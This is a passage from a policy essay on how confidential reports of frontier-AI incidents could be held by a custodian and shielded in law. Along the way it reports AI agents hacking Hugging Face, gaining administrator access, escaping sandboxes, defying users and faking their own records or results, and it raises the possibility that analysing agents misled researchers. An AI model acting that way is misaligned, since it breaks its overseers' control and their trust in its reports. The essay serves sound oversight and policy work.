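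OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they had already seen. To test how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board. A custodian could run the same check on any developer's report, and should ask for the right to do so before the first incident.

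OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the unreleased model had been trained. At the top of the report, the researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This statement is useful because it helps readers judge the cuts without seeing them, but only if they trust the researchers.

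METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Its dependence on companies' goodwill may be a more serious weakness. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They were certainly not timid in what they published, which ran to 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

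The researchers also depended on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and future custodians will find this kind of dependence hard to avoid. Nobody could read over a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. The researchers caught these agents making mistakes and judging the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them.

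METR wants more than it got and has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The candidates for frontier AI

Kolt and colleagues named the American and British AI safety institutes as possible recipients of reports in 2024. The institutes are still good candidates because they employ people who test frontier models, they can't fine anyone, and governments know how to handle dangerous secrets. NIST, which houses the American institute, is about the closest equivalent in AI to NASA's position in aviation.

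A government AI institute's purpose can change before the reports it holds can be removed. In 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after a change of president. Neither change exposed any reports, but a developer that files in confidence today has to guess what the next government or White House task force will want to do with the file. An institute that tests models may also have incidents of its own, which would make it both reporter and custodian.

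**The Frontier Model Forum** could probably start soonest, because its members already exchange safety information through it and know its staff. But those members also fund the Forum, so they would have an interest in how it handled a report that embarrassed one of them. Outsiders can't check how well the existing exchange works. The Forum also wants near misses kept out of mandatory reporting, which would give it a stake in showing that voluntary reporting is enough. It could meet part of these objections by giving outsiders a majority on a separate board for incident reports.

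The Linux Foundation says SAFE's governing structure would represent the whole field, including makers of open and proprietary systems. A membership of a hundred or more would dilute the influence of any one company. But the organisation does not exist yet, and public bodies would only observe. Accascina, writing in CircleID, compares this with the creation of ICANN, the private body that coordinates internet names. ICANN's founders assumed they could add international legitimacy later, and by his count that took nearly twenty years. He would give public-interest institutions such as the OECD a say in SAFE's categories and in how it distributes lessons, but no access to confidential reports. He would let the company involved in an incident correct errors and point out dangers, but not decide alone whether publication is safe.

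**METR** has the strongest record of the four on skill and trust, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have let it examine incidents. But it also evaluates companies' models and publishes its judgements. It has already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results. A company might hesitate to report a small failure to the people who will assess its next model. METR would also need far more staff and much stronger security to run a permanent archive.

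CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that an independent outside body receive reports and a separate agency investigate significant incidents. The custodian's own work can also be divided, as it was when airlines in Asia and the Pacific wanted to pool safety data. The Flight Safety Foundation, an advocacy group, developed the rules for a demonstration project, and MITRE supplied the technical capability.

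A similar division looks most promising for AI. An independent non-profit would hold the reports, under conditions that a government sets and publishes, and developers would have a minority of seats on its board. METR or a similar group would investigate the few cases that need it. Government institutes would receive whatever the law requires and whatever is too dangerous for a private body to keep. Developers would probably have to pay for much of this. If six of them paid equal shares each year, any one could threaten to withhold a sixth of that money, so the non-profit should collect several years' fees in advance.

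### One report and the controls around it

The SAFE draft rightly states, in a line the Linux Foundation quotes, that "trust is not a security control". A reporter needs to know what would happen if a staff member were careless, bribed or curious.

Suppose agents at a developer called Alder find an unknown flaw in a backup program that thousands of companies use. They exploit it to read an administrator's password, leave their sandbox and spend eleven minutes on the open internet before a monitor stops them. Alder's report contains a two-page narrative, three million lines of agent logs, the working exploit and a note on the training that made the agents so persistent. The custodian might divide the report as follows. The periods are only suggestions.

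| Part of the report | Who can open it | When the custodian deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's name and contact details | Two intake staff | When the analysts have no more questions |
| Narrative | Analysts assigned to the case | After two years |
| Agent logs | The same analysts, on machines with no internet connection | After two years |
| Working exploit | Three of five keyholders acting together | When the vendor's fix has passed a test |
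| Training details | One named analyst | When the case closes |
| De-identified lesson and a reusable test | Members at once; the public after the fix | Never |

Before sending the report, Alder changes the stolen password and deletes it from the logs. It also computes a fingerprint of each file, a short code that will no longer match if anyone later alters the file. Fingerprints matter more in AI than elsewhere because the AI being reported may have tampered with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only as small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. A fingerprint can't reveal tampering that happened before Alder computed it, so Alder should copy its logs as soon as an alert goes off.

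Alder uploads encrypted files. The system gives the case a number and stores Alder's name in a separate database, on separate machines run by different staff. Someone who stole the case files would therefore not also get a list of companies. Storing the name separately protects less here than it does in aviation, because three million lines of logs will be full of server and model names that identify Alder to any specialist. The custodian should restrict the logs as tightly as the name.

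When an analyst asks whether the same company keeps having the same failure, it is safer to have the intake staff check and store only the answer than to give each developer a permanent code. If the story of one case got out, a permanent code would connect the developer to every other report it had filed.

Encryption protects an exploit file only as well as somebody protects the key, so the custodian splits the key among several keyholders. The usual method is one the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To require any two keyholders, the system draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each keyholder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and so the key, but one point alone reveals nothing because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use arithmetic on a large but finite set of whole numbers,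 which makes the secrecy exact. To require three keyholders, the system uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

The five keyholders might be two officers of the custodian, a trustee from a university, a security specialist and a lawyer in another country. Opening the file should not require all five, because if each is out of reach 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be missing on about 23 per cent of occasions. At least three will be available on all but about 0.1 per cent of occasions. Splitting the key does not protect the file once it is open, so the keyholders should open it only on an isolated machine and watch what the analyst does with it.

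Some material should never enter the archive. If Alder's agents had produced instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, the custodian would gain nothing by storing the text. It could refer Alder to a government biosecurity agency and keep only a note that the agency had the details.

**Analysis.** Two analysts take the case. The people best qualified to read agent logs often have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. A custodian that refused to hire them would struggle to understand its own reports. It could instead require staff to declare these ties, sell their shares and stay off cases that involve a former employer. It could also bar them from joining a developer for, say, a year after they leave. A colleague on loan from a rival of Alder should not see the case, even though such loans work well at INPO.

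The analysts will need AI to get through the logs. If they used a commercial service, they would be either sending Alder's secrets to a competitor or using Alder's own model to evaluate Alder's agents. They should run an openly available model on the custodian's machines, even if it is somewhat weaker, and check samples of its output by hand.

Every time someone opens, searches or copies a file, the system records it in a log that the analysts and their managers can't edit. Somebody outside the team checks the log each week for analysts who have opened cases that aren't theirs. The log is sensitive too, because a burst of activity on the day of a well-known outage would suggest who had filed a report. MITRE's general terms for its file-exchange service, which let MITRE log all activity and withdraw access when a project ends, are a useful minimum.

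**Warnings.** The company that makes the backup program needs the exploit, or enough of it to write a fix, but not Alder's name or its logs. Other developers need to know that agents may attack the program and how to test for it. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a coordination centre that would route reports in this way to everyone a flaw affects. They recognise that a flaw which carries over to other systems can do more harm if news of it spreads before the fix. The custodian might therefore tell members on the first day to disconnect the backup program from their test machines, and explain why only after the vendor has finished the fix.

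Researchers may later want to study Alder's case alongside others. The rules of N3C, an American archive of patient records from many hospitals, would suit this kind of research. N3C's *Governance, Leadership, and Operations Structures* explains that the archive doesn't identify the contributing sites, gives each project its own workspace, and lets nobody download data. Researchers can take out only summary results or figures for publication, and staff review each one first.

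**Deletion.** Deleting a file rarely removes every backup. If the custodian encrypts each case with a separate key, it can make every copy unreadable by destroying that key. It should delete files on a published timetable rather than case by case, because a custodian that destroys a file just after a court has asked for it will be in serious legal trouble. Keeping the logs for two years is a compromise between the danger of holding them and the loss of evidence that analysts may want later.

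**Breach.** The custodian should plan as if a thief will one day get in. On discovering a theft, staff would cut off access, preserve the access log and work out which cases the thief could have read. They would call Alder the same day, and also the maker of the backup program if the flaw was still unfixed, even if they didn't yet know how the theft had happened. They need to keep the phone numbers outside the breached system. The published timetable also helps, because an exploit deleted after the fix can't be stolen, so staff don't need to call anyone about it.

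### If the custodian closes or its government changes course

An AI custodian could adopt the closure rule for patient safety organisations. An organisation that loses its official listing must return its reports to the hospitals that supplied them or, if those hospitals agree, transfer them to another listed organisation. If neither is practicable, it must destroy them. The members of an AI scheme should name a successor when they join, since they are unlikely to agree on one once the custodian is failing. Alder's reports should be returned or destroyed by default, unless it consents to a transfer. The de-identified lessons and tests should go to the successor and to the public so that they aren't lost when the custodian closes.

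A change of policy is harder to plan for. A new government might order an institute to share its archive with prosecutors, or replace its leaders with people willing to do so. An agreement can limit the use of reports to safety, as the ASIAS agreements do. It can also require the custodian to warn members of any proposed change in time for them to withdraw their reports. But a legislature can override an agreement, and a court may freeze the archive before members can withdraw anything. A private custodian with keyholders in two countries would be slower to hand over reports, though its officers would still have to obey the law where they live.

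From the start, the custodian should also set aside money for an orderly closure, because an organisation that is closing has often run out of money.

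## What law keeps reports secret, and where does it fail?

The agreements that govern ASIAS bind only the people and companies that signed them. If an analyst sold an airline's data to a rival, the airline could sue for breach of contract, and that threat probably deters most people. But journalists, victims' lawyers and prosecutors have not signed the agreements, and a custodian cannot refuse a court order to produce a file just because it promised secrecy. It needs a legal privilege or a statute that protects the file. American privileges and statutes protect a report from only some of the people who might ask for it.

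### A journalist

The Freedom of Information Act entitles anyone to a federal agency's records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It does not cover private bodies, so a journalist can't use it to get files from the Frontier Model Forum or METR. Federal funding alone does not change that. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a federally funded private group's research data were not agency records, because the agency had never obtained them. A custodian based at a public university might have to answer requests under its state's records law. And if the government hired a non-profit to store an agency's files, those files would still be agency records under the Act.

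A report becomes an agency record once NIST has it. To withhold it, NIST would then probably rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and also commercial or financial information that comes from outside the government and is "privileged or confidential". Federal courts in Washington, D.C. define a trade secret narrowly, as something like a formula or process for making goods, so most incident reports would have to qualify under the second category.

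The leading case on voluntary reports came from nuclear power. INPO, the industry's own safety body, gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports based on candid comments from plant workers, on condition that the regulator did not pass them on. A campaign group asked for the reports in 1984. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held by seven votes to four that commercial information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release such information to the public.

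The regulator could have ordered the utilities to hand over the same reports. The campaigners argued that agencies and industries would now agree on "voluntary" submission to keep reports from the public. They also alleged that the regulator had dropped plans for much wider mandatory reporting when INPO offered to run its own system. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way gives the public the most information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, objected in dissent that a company could make a type of information confidential just by withholding it for long enough.

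There was some evidence that private warnings left the public less informed about nuclear safety. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* reported that about 12 times in two years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had issued no public notice of a safety problem because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had already warned its members privately. The same could happen with frontier AI if developers report near misses only through voluntary channels.

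In 2019 the Supreme Court broadened the exemption further. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked how much each grocer took in from the federal food-assistance programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is essential, and it rejected an older test that required substantial competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the partial dissent of Justice Stephen Breyer, who would have required genuine harm to the owner's business and objected to the public losing access "whenever government and business wish it so".

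NIST should put an explicit assurance of confidentiality on its reporting form, which it could do at no cost. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, courts have refused to protect information that an agency had announced it would publish. One court treated a loan form's reference to the Act as a warning that the government might disclose what applicants wrote.

A near-miss report is less certain to count as "commercial". INPO's reports qualified because releasing them could affect the utilities' business. In 2023, in a dispute over contractors' names, the same appeals court held that the information itself must be commercial, and that commercial consequences from disclosing it are not enough. An Illinois court had earlier found that medical emergencies on commercial flights were chance events and that information about them was not commercial. A journalist requesting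 a report could argue the same about an agent's escape from a sandbox. The developer would answer that the report shows how it builds and tests a product. That argument is stronger for details of training than for an account of who dismissed an alert.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of incidents, and the more they publish, the harder it may become for them to swear that they customarily keep such information private. They could reply that they publish selected summaries and keep the underlying reports private.

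Proving the custom could also expose the reporter. Judges have rejected unsworn company letters and agencies' own impressions of how an industry behaves. If one of half a dozen developers filed a sworn statement in a public court case, the filing would reveal who had reported. But one court accepted statements from agencies whose staff had contacted the businesses, and another protected the names of companies in a federal security pilot. NIST should collect evidence of the custom when a report arrives, before anyone asks for it.

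Since 2016 an agency must also foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. According to the Department of Justice's guide, courts disagree about what counts as harm. Courts in Washington and New York look for harm to the company's business, while one in California has held that the loss of privacy is itself the harm. The exemption covers only information from outside the government. If NIST analyzed several reports, the parts of its analysis that restated what developers had told it would qualify, but NIST would need a different exemption to withhold its own conclusions.

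Under a 1987 executive order, an agency would generally warn a developer before releasing material the developer had marked as confidential, and the developer could sue to stop the release. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, punishes officials who disclose business secrets without legal authority.

The copy that goes to the National Security Agency would be harder to obtain, because a 1959 law lets the agency withhold information about its activities. The Freedom of Information Act might not cover a report to the White House task force, because it excludes White House bodies that only advise the president. It would still apply to copies held by ordinary agencies.

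Aviation safety reports have firmer protection because Congress has given the FAA a power that NIST lacks. Under a 1996 statute, the FAA can designate a type of voluntary safety information as protected by order, then refuse requests for it without arguing over whether each document is commercial. FAA's *14CFR Part193* (2022), which gives the background to the regulations that carry out the statute, describes two of the programmes the agency had in mind, one based on flight-recorder data and the other on airline employees' reports. Before designating information, the FAA must find, among other things, that it is provided voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, and that disclosure would discourage people from providing more, according to eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*

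The FAA's *Designation of Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) Information As Protected* (2016) extended this protection to disclosures by companies that design and manufacture aircraft and parts. These companies resemble AI developers more closely than individual pilots do.

The FAA finalised the newest order in October 2026. It covers the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which replaced the board that governed ASIAS. AVweb reports that the order protects safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information on whether companies have made recommended improvements. Protection can last indefinitely, but the FAA may release de-identified or aggregated material to explain a rule change or share a safety finding.

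The order does not protect information about possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct, substance abuse and some other misconduct. The draft, in FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), also excluded reports that "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Most near misses involve a lapse by somebody, so an AI scheme that copied those words would leave reporters unsure whether they were protected. Readers could disagree, for example, about whether OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue was an honest misjudgement or a lack of judgement.

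### A plaintiff

Somebody who sues a developer can demand relevant documents from it and subpoena them from a custodian that isn't a party to the case. A contract can't exempt them from these demands, but it can require the custodian to warn the reporter and ask the judge for a protective order, which restricts who may read the documents.

After two air crashes, courts reached opposite rulings on whether airline safety reports could be kept secret. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The families' lawyers asked for reports that the airline's pilots had filed under its safety action programme. In 1997 a federal court in Florida refused to apply a general privilege for companies' self-criticism, but it recognised a new, qualified privilege for the pilots' reports because the programme depended on confidentiality. The privilege was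 qualified, so the families could have overcome it by showing enough need, but the court found that they had not.

In August 2006 a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The families' lawyers asked for the same type of report. This time, in 2008, a federal court in Kentucky found no privilege in any statute, regulation or judge-made rule. Congress and the FAA had both considered how to protect such reports, and had restricted what the government could disclose without creating a privilege against plaintiffs, so the court saw no reason to add one.

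Neither ruling binds other courts. The Lexington reasoning seems the safer guide for AI, because judges are generally reluctant to create new privileges and developers have nothing like the two decades of confidential reporting that aviation had by 1997. It also shows that an FAA order binds only the FAA and the agencies that receive the information from it, so a plaintiff can still ask the airline for its own copy.

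A company that has lawyers direct its investigation, as National Law Review advised, may still fail to gain legal privilege, or may lose it later. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant, but a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over because it would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. Most federal appeals courts also hold that if a company shows a privileged document to an outsider, even a government agency, it gives up the privilege against everyone. A developer that sent its lawyers' analysis to a custodian could therefore lose the privilege.

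**The patient safety privilege.** The 2005 law that created patient safety organisations gives much stronger protection to reports made to them. Reports and analysis that a hospital prepares for such an organisation are privileged in federal and state courts, so plaintiffs can't obtain them or use them as evidence. The privilege covers the hospital's own copy as well as the organisation's, which closes the gap that the Lexington families used. It does not cover original medical records or anything the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system.

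State courts then had to decide whether the privilege covers records that other laws require. A patient at the University of Kentucky's hospital died after spinal surgery, and her estate asked for a nurse's report of the event. The hospital had created the report in its patient safety system, but state regulations also required hospitals to keep incident reports. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover a report that state law required.

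Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court narrowed its position. It held that a hospital that meets its state reporting duties can keep the rest of its safety system private. If the hospital hasn't met them, a judge can review the system privately and release the information that belonged in the missing reports. *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a Florida Supreme Court decision, was closer to the first Kentucky ruling. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse incidents, and the court held that the federal privilege did not cover records that state law required hospitals to create or maintain.

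Federal courts have been more willing to protect hospitals' records. In a 2024 case involving BayCare, a Florida hospital group, a federal appeals court held that a record does not lose the privilege just because the hospital also uses it for something else. A Florida hospital may therefore face different rules depending on whether the patient's lawyer sues in state or federal court.

These cases matter for AI because the law may come to require developers to report more of what they now volunteer, as GovAI recommends for near misses. The Kentucky court's second answer seems the best to copy. A developer would put the facts that the law requires in one document and its candid analysis in another, and only the second would be privileged. If the first was missing or empty, a judge could take the facts from the second.

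A 2002 cybersecurity law protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security, if they mark it with a statement claiming protection. The information is then exempt from public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Sharing it with the department does not waive any privilege.

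An AI developer could use this law for some reports. If its agents found a flaw in software that hospitals or power companies run, it could easily show the connection to critical infrastructure. That connection would be much harder to show in a report about a model that hid its mistakes from a user. The developer would also have to send the report to Homeland Security, not only to NIST and the NSA. The law does not stop plaintiffs from obtaining the same facts from the developer's own files.

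Congress wrote a more complete clause in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. The clause bars the report, and any document a company creates solely to prepare it, from evidence and pre-trial disclosure. It does not protect the underlying logs. Because the clause deals with cyber incidents, it would not cover many control incidents, but its wording would need little change to cover them.

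### A prosecutor

None of these protections does much to keep reports from criminal investigators. A grand jury can subpoena a private custodian's files, and a judge can issue a warrant for them. A company can't withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination belongs only to individuals.

Of these laws, the patient safety law does the most to keep reports from prosecutors. A prosecutor can get privileged material only after a judge has examined it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case, and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The 2002 infrastructure law, by contrast, allows officials to use protected information to investigate or prosecute a crime.

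A contract can require the custodian to tell the reporter about a subpoena, unless a court forbids it, and to challenge a demand that is too broad. It can also limit how much information the custodian keeps and could therefore be made to hand over. NASA, for example, no longer has the pilot's name once it has processed a routine report. But federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. A custodian that deleted records ahead of schedule because it expected an investigation could be committing a more serious offence than any the developer had committed.

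### Another agency

A developer may trust NIST with a report but not the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps to lead the White House task force. Exemption 4 does not stop NIST from sharing the report with the commission, because it concerns only release to the public. One agency can often pass information to another without the company's agreement, and no law comparable to the patient safety statute clearly forbids NIST from doing so. NIST could sign an agreement not to share reports with enforcement agencies, but a later administration could cancel it.

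Under the FAA's draft order, another agency could receive protected information only if it met the requirements in the regulations, and a private participant would have to give a written assurance. Any agency that receives the information from the FAA must, by statute, keep it from the public. These rules limit who sees the information, but they do not by themselves stop a safety agency from acting on it.

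The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 restricts how agencies can use the "cyber threat indicators" that companies share under it, which include descriptions of security flaws and of methods for defeating a safeguard. Federal and state agencies may not use these indicators to regulate the company's lawful activities, although they may use them to inform rules on cybersecurity. The shared material is also exempt from public-records laws, and sharing it with the government does not waive legal privilege. The Act would cover a technical account of how an AI agent got through a firewall, but probably not an explanation of why nobody responded to the alarm.

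The Act also lapses too often for companies to build a permanent reporting scheme on it, and a developer has to check whether it is in force. It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months and, after another short gap early in 2026, extended it to 30 September 2026. Anything shared after that date has the Act's protection only if Congress has extended it again, but material shared while the Act was in force stays protected.

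Regulators can also obtain reports held by private custodians. The Federal Trade Commission can issue a formal demand for documents to a company or non-profit that holds evidence relevant to an investigation, and can ask a court to enforce it. The confidentiality contract only stops the custodian from handing over the file on an informal request, so the Commission has to use the formal procedure.

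### A legislature

Agencies may not use the Freedom of Information Act to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could ask NIST for a developer's report even if a journalist had failed to get it. The 2002 infrastructure law also permits disclosure to congressional committees and Congress's auditors. Agencies generally treat a request from a member of Congress acting alone much like one from the public.

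Committees can also subpoena private bodies, and committees don't regard themselves as bound by the privileges that courts recognise. A witness who defies a valid subpoena risks prosecution for contempt. A contract could require the custodian to insist on a subpoena and to ask the committee to read the report in private, but the committee could refuse that request. If a member then read the report aloud in a hearing, the Constitution would protect the member from being sued for it.

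Secrecy therefore depends partly on whether a report is politically interesting. A committee is unlikely to care about a report of a misconfigured server, but if an AI agent from the same company later causes a public disaster, that report may be the first document the committee wants.

### A foreign authority

American legal privileges don't bind the European Commission, which can demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models and fine those that refuse. The Commission can bypass an American custodian and ask the developer directly, and a developer that sells its models in Europe can't easily ignore the demand.

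People involved in foreign proceedings can also obtain documents through American courts. The chipmaker AMD had complained to the European Commission about its rival Intel and wanted Intel's documents as evidence. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge may, but need not, order disclosure for use in such a proceeding. The lower court eventually refused AMD's request. The statute that authorizes these orders respects any privilege that applies, so a privileged report would be safer than one protected only by a confidentiality agreement.

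Storing reports abroad does not always protect them, because American courts can order a company under their jurisdiction to produce documents held in another country, sometimes even when that country's law forbids it. A custodian with officers in two countries may also receive legal demands from both.

### What the AI laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, exempts developers' reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records law. It also exempts employees' reports under the law's whistleblower provisions and companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The state's emergency services office and its attorney general may still pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity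 and national security. The exemption does not create a privilege in court, and it probably doesn't cover a voluntary report of an event that fell short of a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 broadly follow California's approach. If a report fell outside their confidentiality provisions, its secrecy would depend on the state's general records law. Both states' records laws protect commercial information whose release would damage the company's competitive position. A developer would therefore have to show competitive harm, not just embarrassment, although the Supreme Court removed the competitive harm requirement from the federal test in 2019.

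The EU AI Act has the most detailed confidentiality clause. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The duty covers serious-incident reports from the providers of the most capable models. But it allows authorities to exchange information and warnings, and it does not override duties to give evidence under criminal law. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality.

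Journalists can request the Commission's documents under a separate regulation. The Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The American exemption has no such override. After a serious accident, a European court could decide that the public interest in the warnings outweighed the developer's interest in keeping them secret.

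Congress has not enacted an equivalent law for AI incident reports. The Secure AI Act lapsed before Congress settled what protection contributors to the Act's database would have.

### One near miss, three recipients

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer whose agents attacked a backup program, has a near miss a few months later. Agents in a test read an administrator's password, and a monitor stops them before they can use it. Alder writes a four-page report on the near miss, in which it admits that an engineer asked in March for someone to change that password and nobody did. No law requires Alder to report any of this.

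If Alder sends the report to NIST, a journalist who asks for it will probably get little. NIST has promised confidentiality, and Alder can swear that it never publishes such reports. But an agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and courts have held that information isn't commercial just because releasing it would damage a company's reputation. NIST is most likely to release the sentence about March.

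Alder could better protect its report by submitting it under a cooperative research agreement with NIST. The law forbids federal laboratories to disclose confidential commercial information that they receive from a partner under such an agreement. It also lets them withhold, for up to five years, similar information that the joint work produces. Alder would still have to show that the sentence about March was commercial.

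**An industry body** doesn't have to give the journalist the report. But if it forwards the full report to six members, a plaintiff's lawyer can subpoena the body or any of those companies, and a competitor has little reason to spend money fighting a subpoena to protect Alder. The body should send members only a de-identified lesson and keep the full report to itself.

A non-profit that holds the only outside copy avoids that problem. It can also delete the report on its published timetable if no lawsuit or investigation is expected. Until it does, a subpoena for the report will probably succeed. NIST could more easily resist a subpoena, because federal agencies have rules that let them refuse private litigants' demands for documents and testimony, though a court can review the refusal.

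| Who asks | Report at NIST | Report at an industry body | Report at a non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Probably refused, perhaps only in part | No right to it | No right to it, unless a public university runs the body |
| Plaintiff | Difficult, since NIST can resist | Yes, by subpoena to the body or any member with a copy | Yes, by subpoena |
| Prosecutor | Yes | Yes, by subpoena or warrant | Yes, by subpoena or warrant |
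| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if NIST agrees to share it | Yes, by formal demand | Yes, by formal demand |
| Committee of Congress | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by subpoena |
| European Commission | Only if the US government shares it | Easier to get from Alder | Easier to get from Alder |

Most of these people would go to Alder for the report rather than to the custodian. If agents later stole a customer's data with another unchanged password and the customer sued Alder, the customer's lawyer would ask Alder for every document about passwords. The lawyer would receive Alder's own copy of the report, no matter whom Alder had sent it to.

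Only a privilege that applies wherever the report is kept would block it, and Congress would have to create one. Congress could take most of the wording from the patient safety law. The privilege would cover Alder's analysis and its exchanges with an approved custodian, but not the agents' logs or anything that another law required Alder to file. The customer's lawyer could still read the logs and question the engineer under oath about the request in March.

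## What should a reporting developer be spared, and what must it still disclose?

A privilege would keep Alder's report out of court, but Alder could still lose the case on the logs and the engineer's testimony. Secrecy limits who can read a report. A developer can have it without immunity, which limits what can happen to the company because of the reported event, and can also have immunity without secrecy.

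### Four kinds of protection

The mildest protection is a promise that a regulator won't use the report itself in an enforcement action. If the regulator hears about Alder's unchanged password from a customer, it can still fine Alder. The public gives up very little, because without the promise Alder would probably not have written the report.

A regulator can also reduce the penalty, as the FAA does when it waives a pilot's suspension. That is a bigger concession, since the regulator forgoes a fine it could have imposed using independent evidence.

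Limits on civil liability are different because they leave victims to bear the loss. If a law barred the customer from suing because Alder had reported promptly, the customer would be left without compensation for the loss of its data. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025 would have protected AI developers from most lawsuits over their software's mistakes, except where they acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. In return, developers would have had to disclose publicly how their systems work. That exchange would do little for incident reporting, because a developer could meet the disclosure requirement without ever admitting a failure.

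The last kind protects the engineer from Alder. A company can promise its staff this protection without waiting for a law, though staff may trust the promise more if a court can enforce it.

The liability relief the White House task force discussed in November seems to belong to the first two kinds, since it involved asking agencies to hold back. According to Shorouk News, officials thought the standards agencies apply after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information, and the relief could last longer than the initial 12 months. Yet in October the head of the task force had told developers whose products hack websites that "you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. The two positions are compatible if developers must repair the damage but escape the fines, though a company's lawyer could not safely assume that officials meant this.

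### When silence is cheaper

A simple model helps to show which of these protections would change a company's behaviour. Suppose a company considers only its own costs. It will report an incident if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught concealing it.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost the company $5 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody finds out, which would cost it $30 million. Silence then costs $3 million on average, so the company doesn't report. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows how each affects the decision.

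| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Cost if caught | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 10% | 30 | 3 | Silence |
| Reporting becomes cheaper | 2 | 10% | 30 | 3 | Report |
| Discovery becomes likelier | 5 | 20% | 30 | 6 | Report |
| Concealment costs more | 5 | 10% | 60 | 6 | Report |
| Regulator waives a fine of 1.5 | 3.5 | 10% | 30 | 3 | Silence |
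| Waiver, plus slightly better detection | 3.5 | 12% | 30 | 3.6 | Report |

The last two rows matter most for policy. If most of the cost comes from lawsuits and lost customers, a regulator's waiver alone may change nothing, but it can be enough if detection also improves slightly.

Under the model, self-interest is enough to make pilots report. If there is a 2 per cent chance that radar caught a pilot's mistake, and a suspension would cost her $20,000 in pay, half an hour spent on a report saves her $400 on average.

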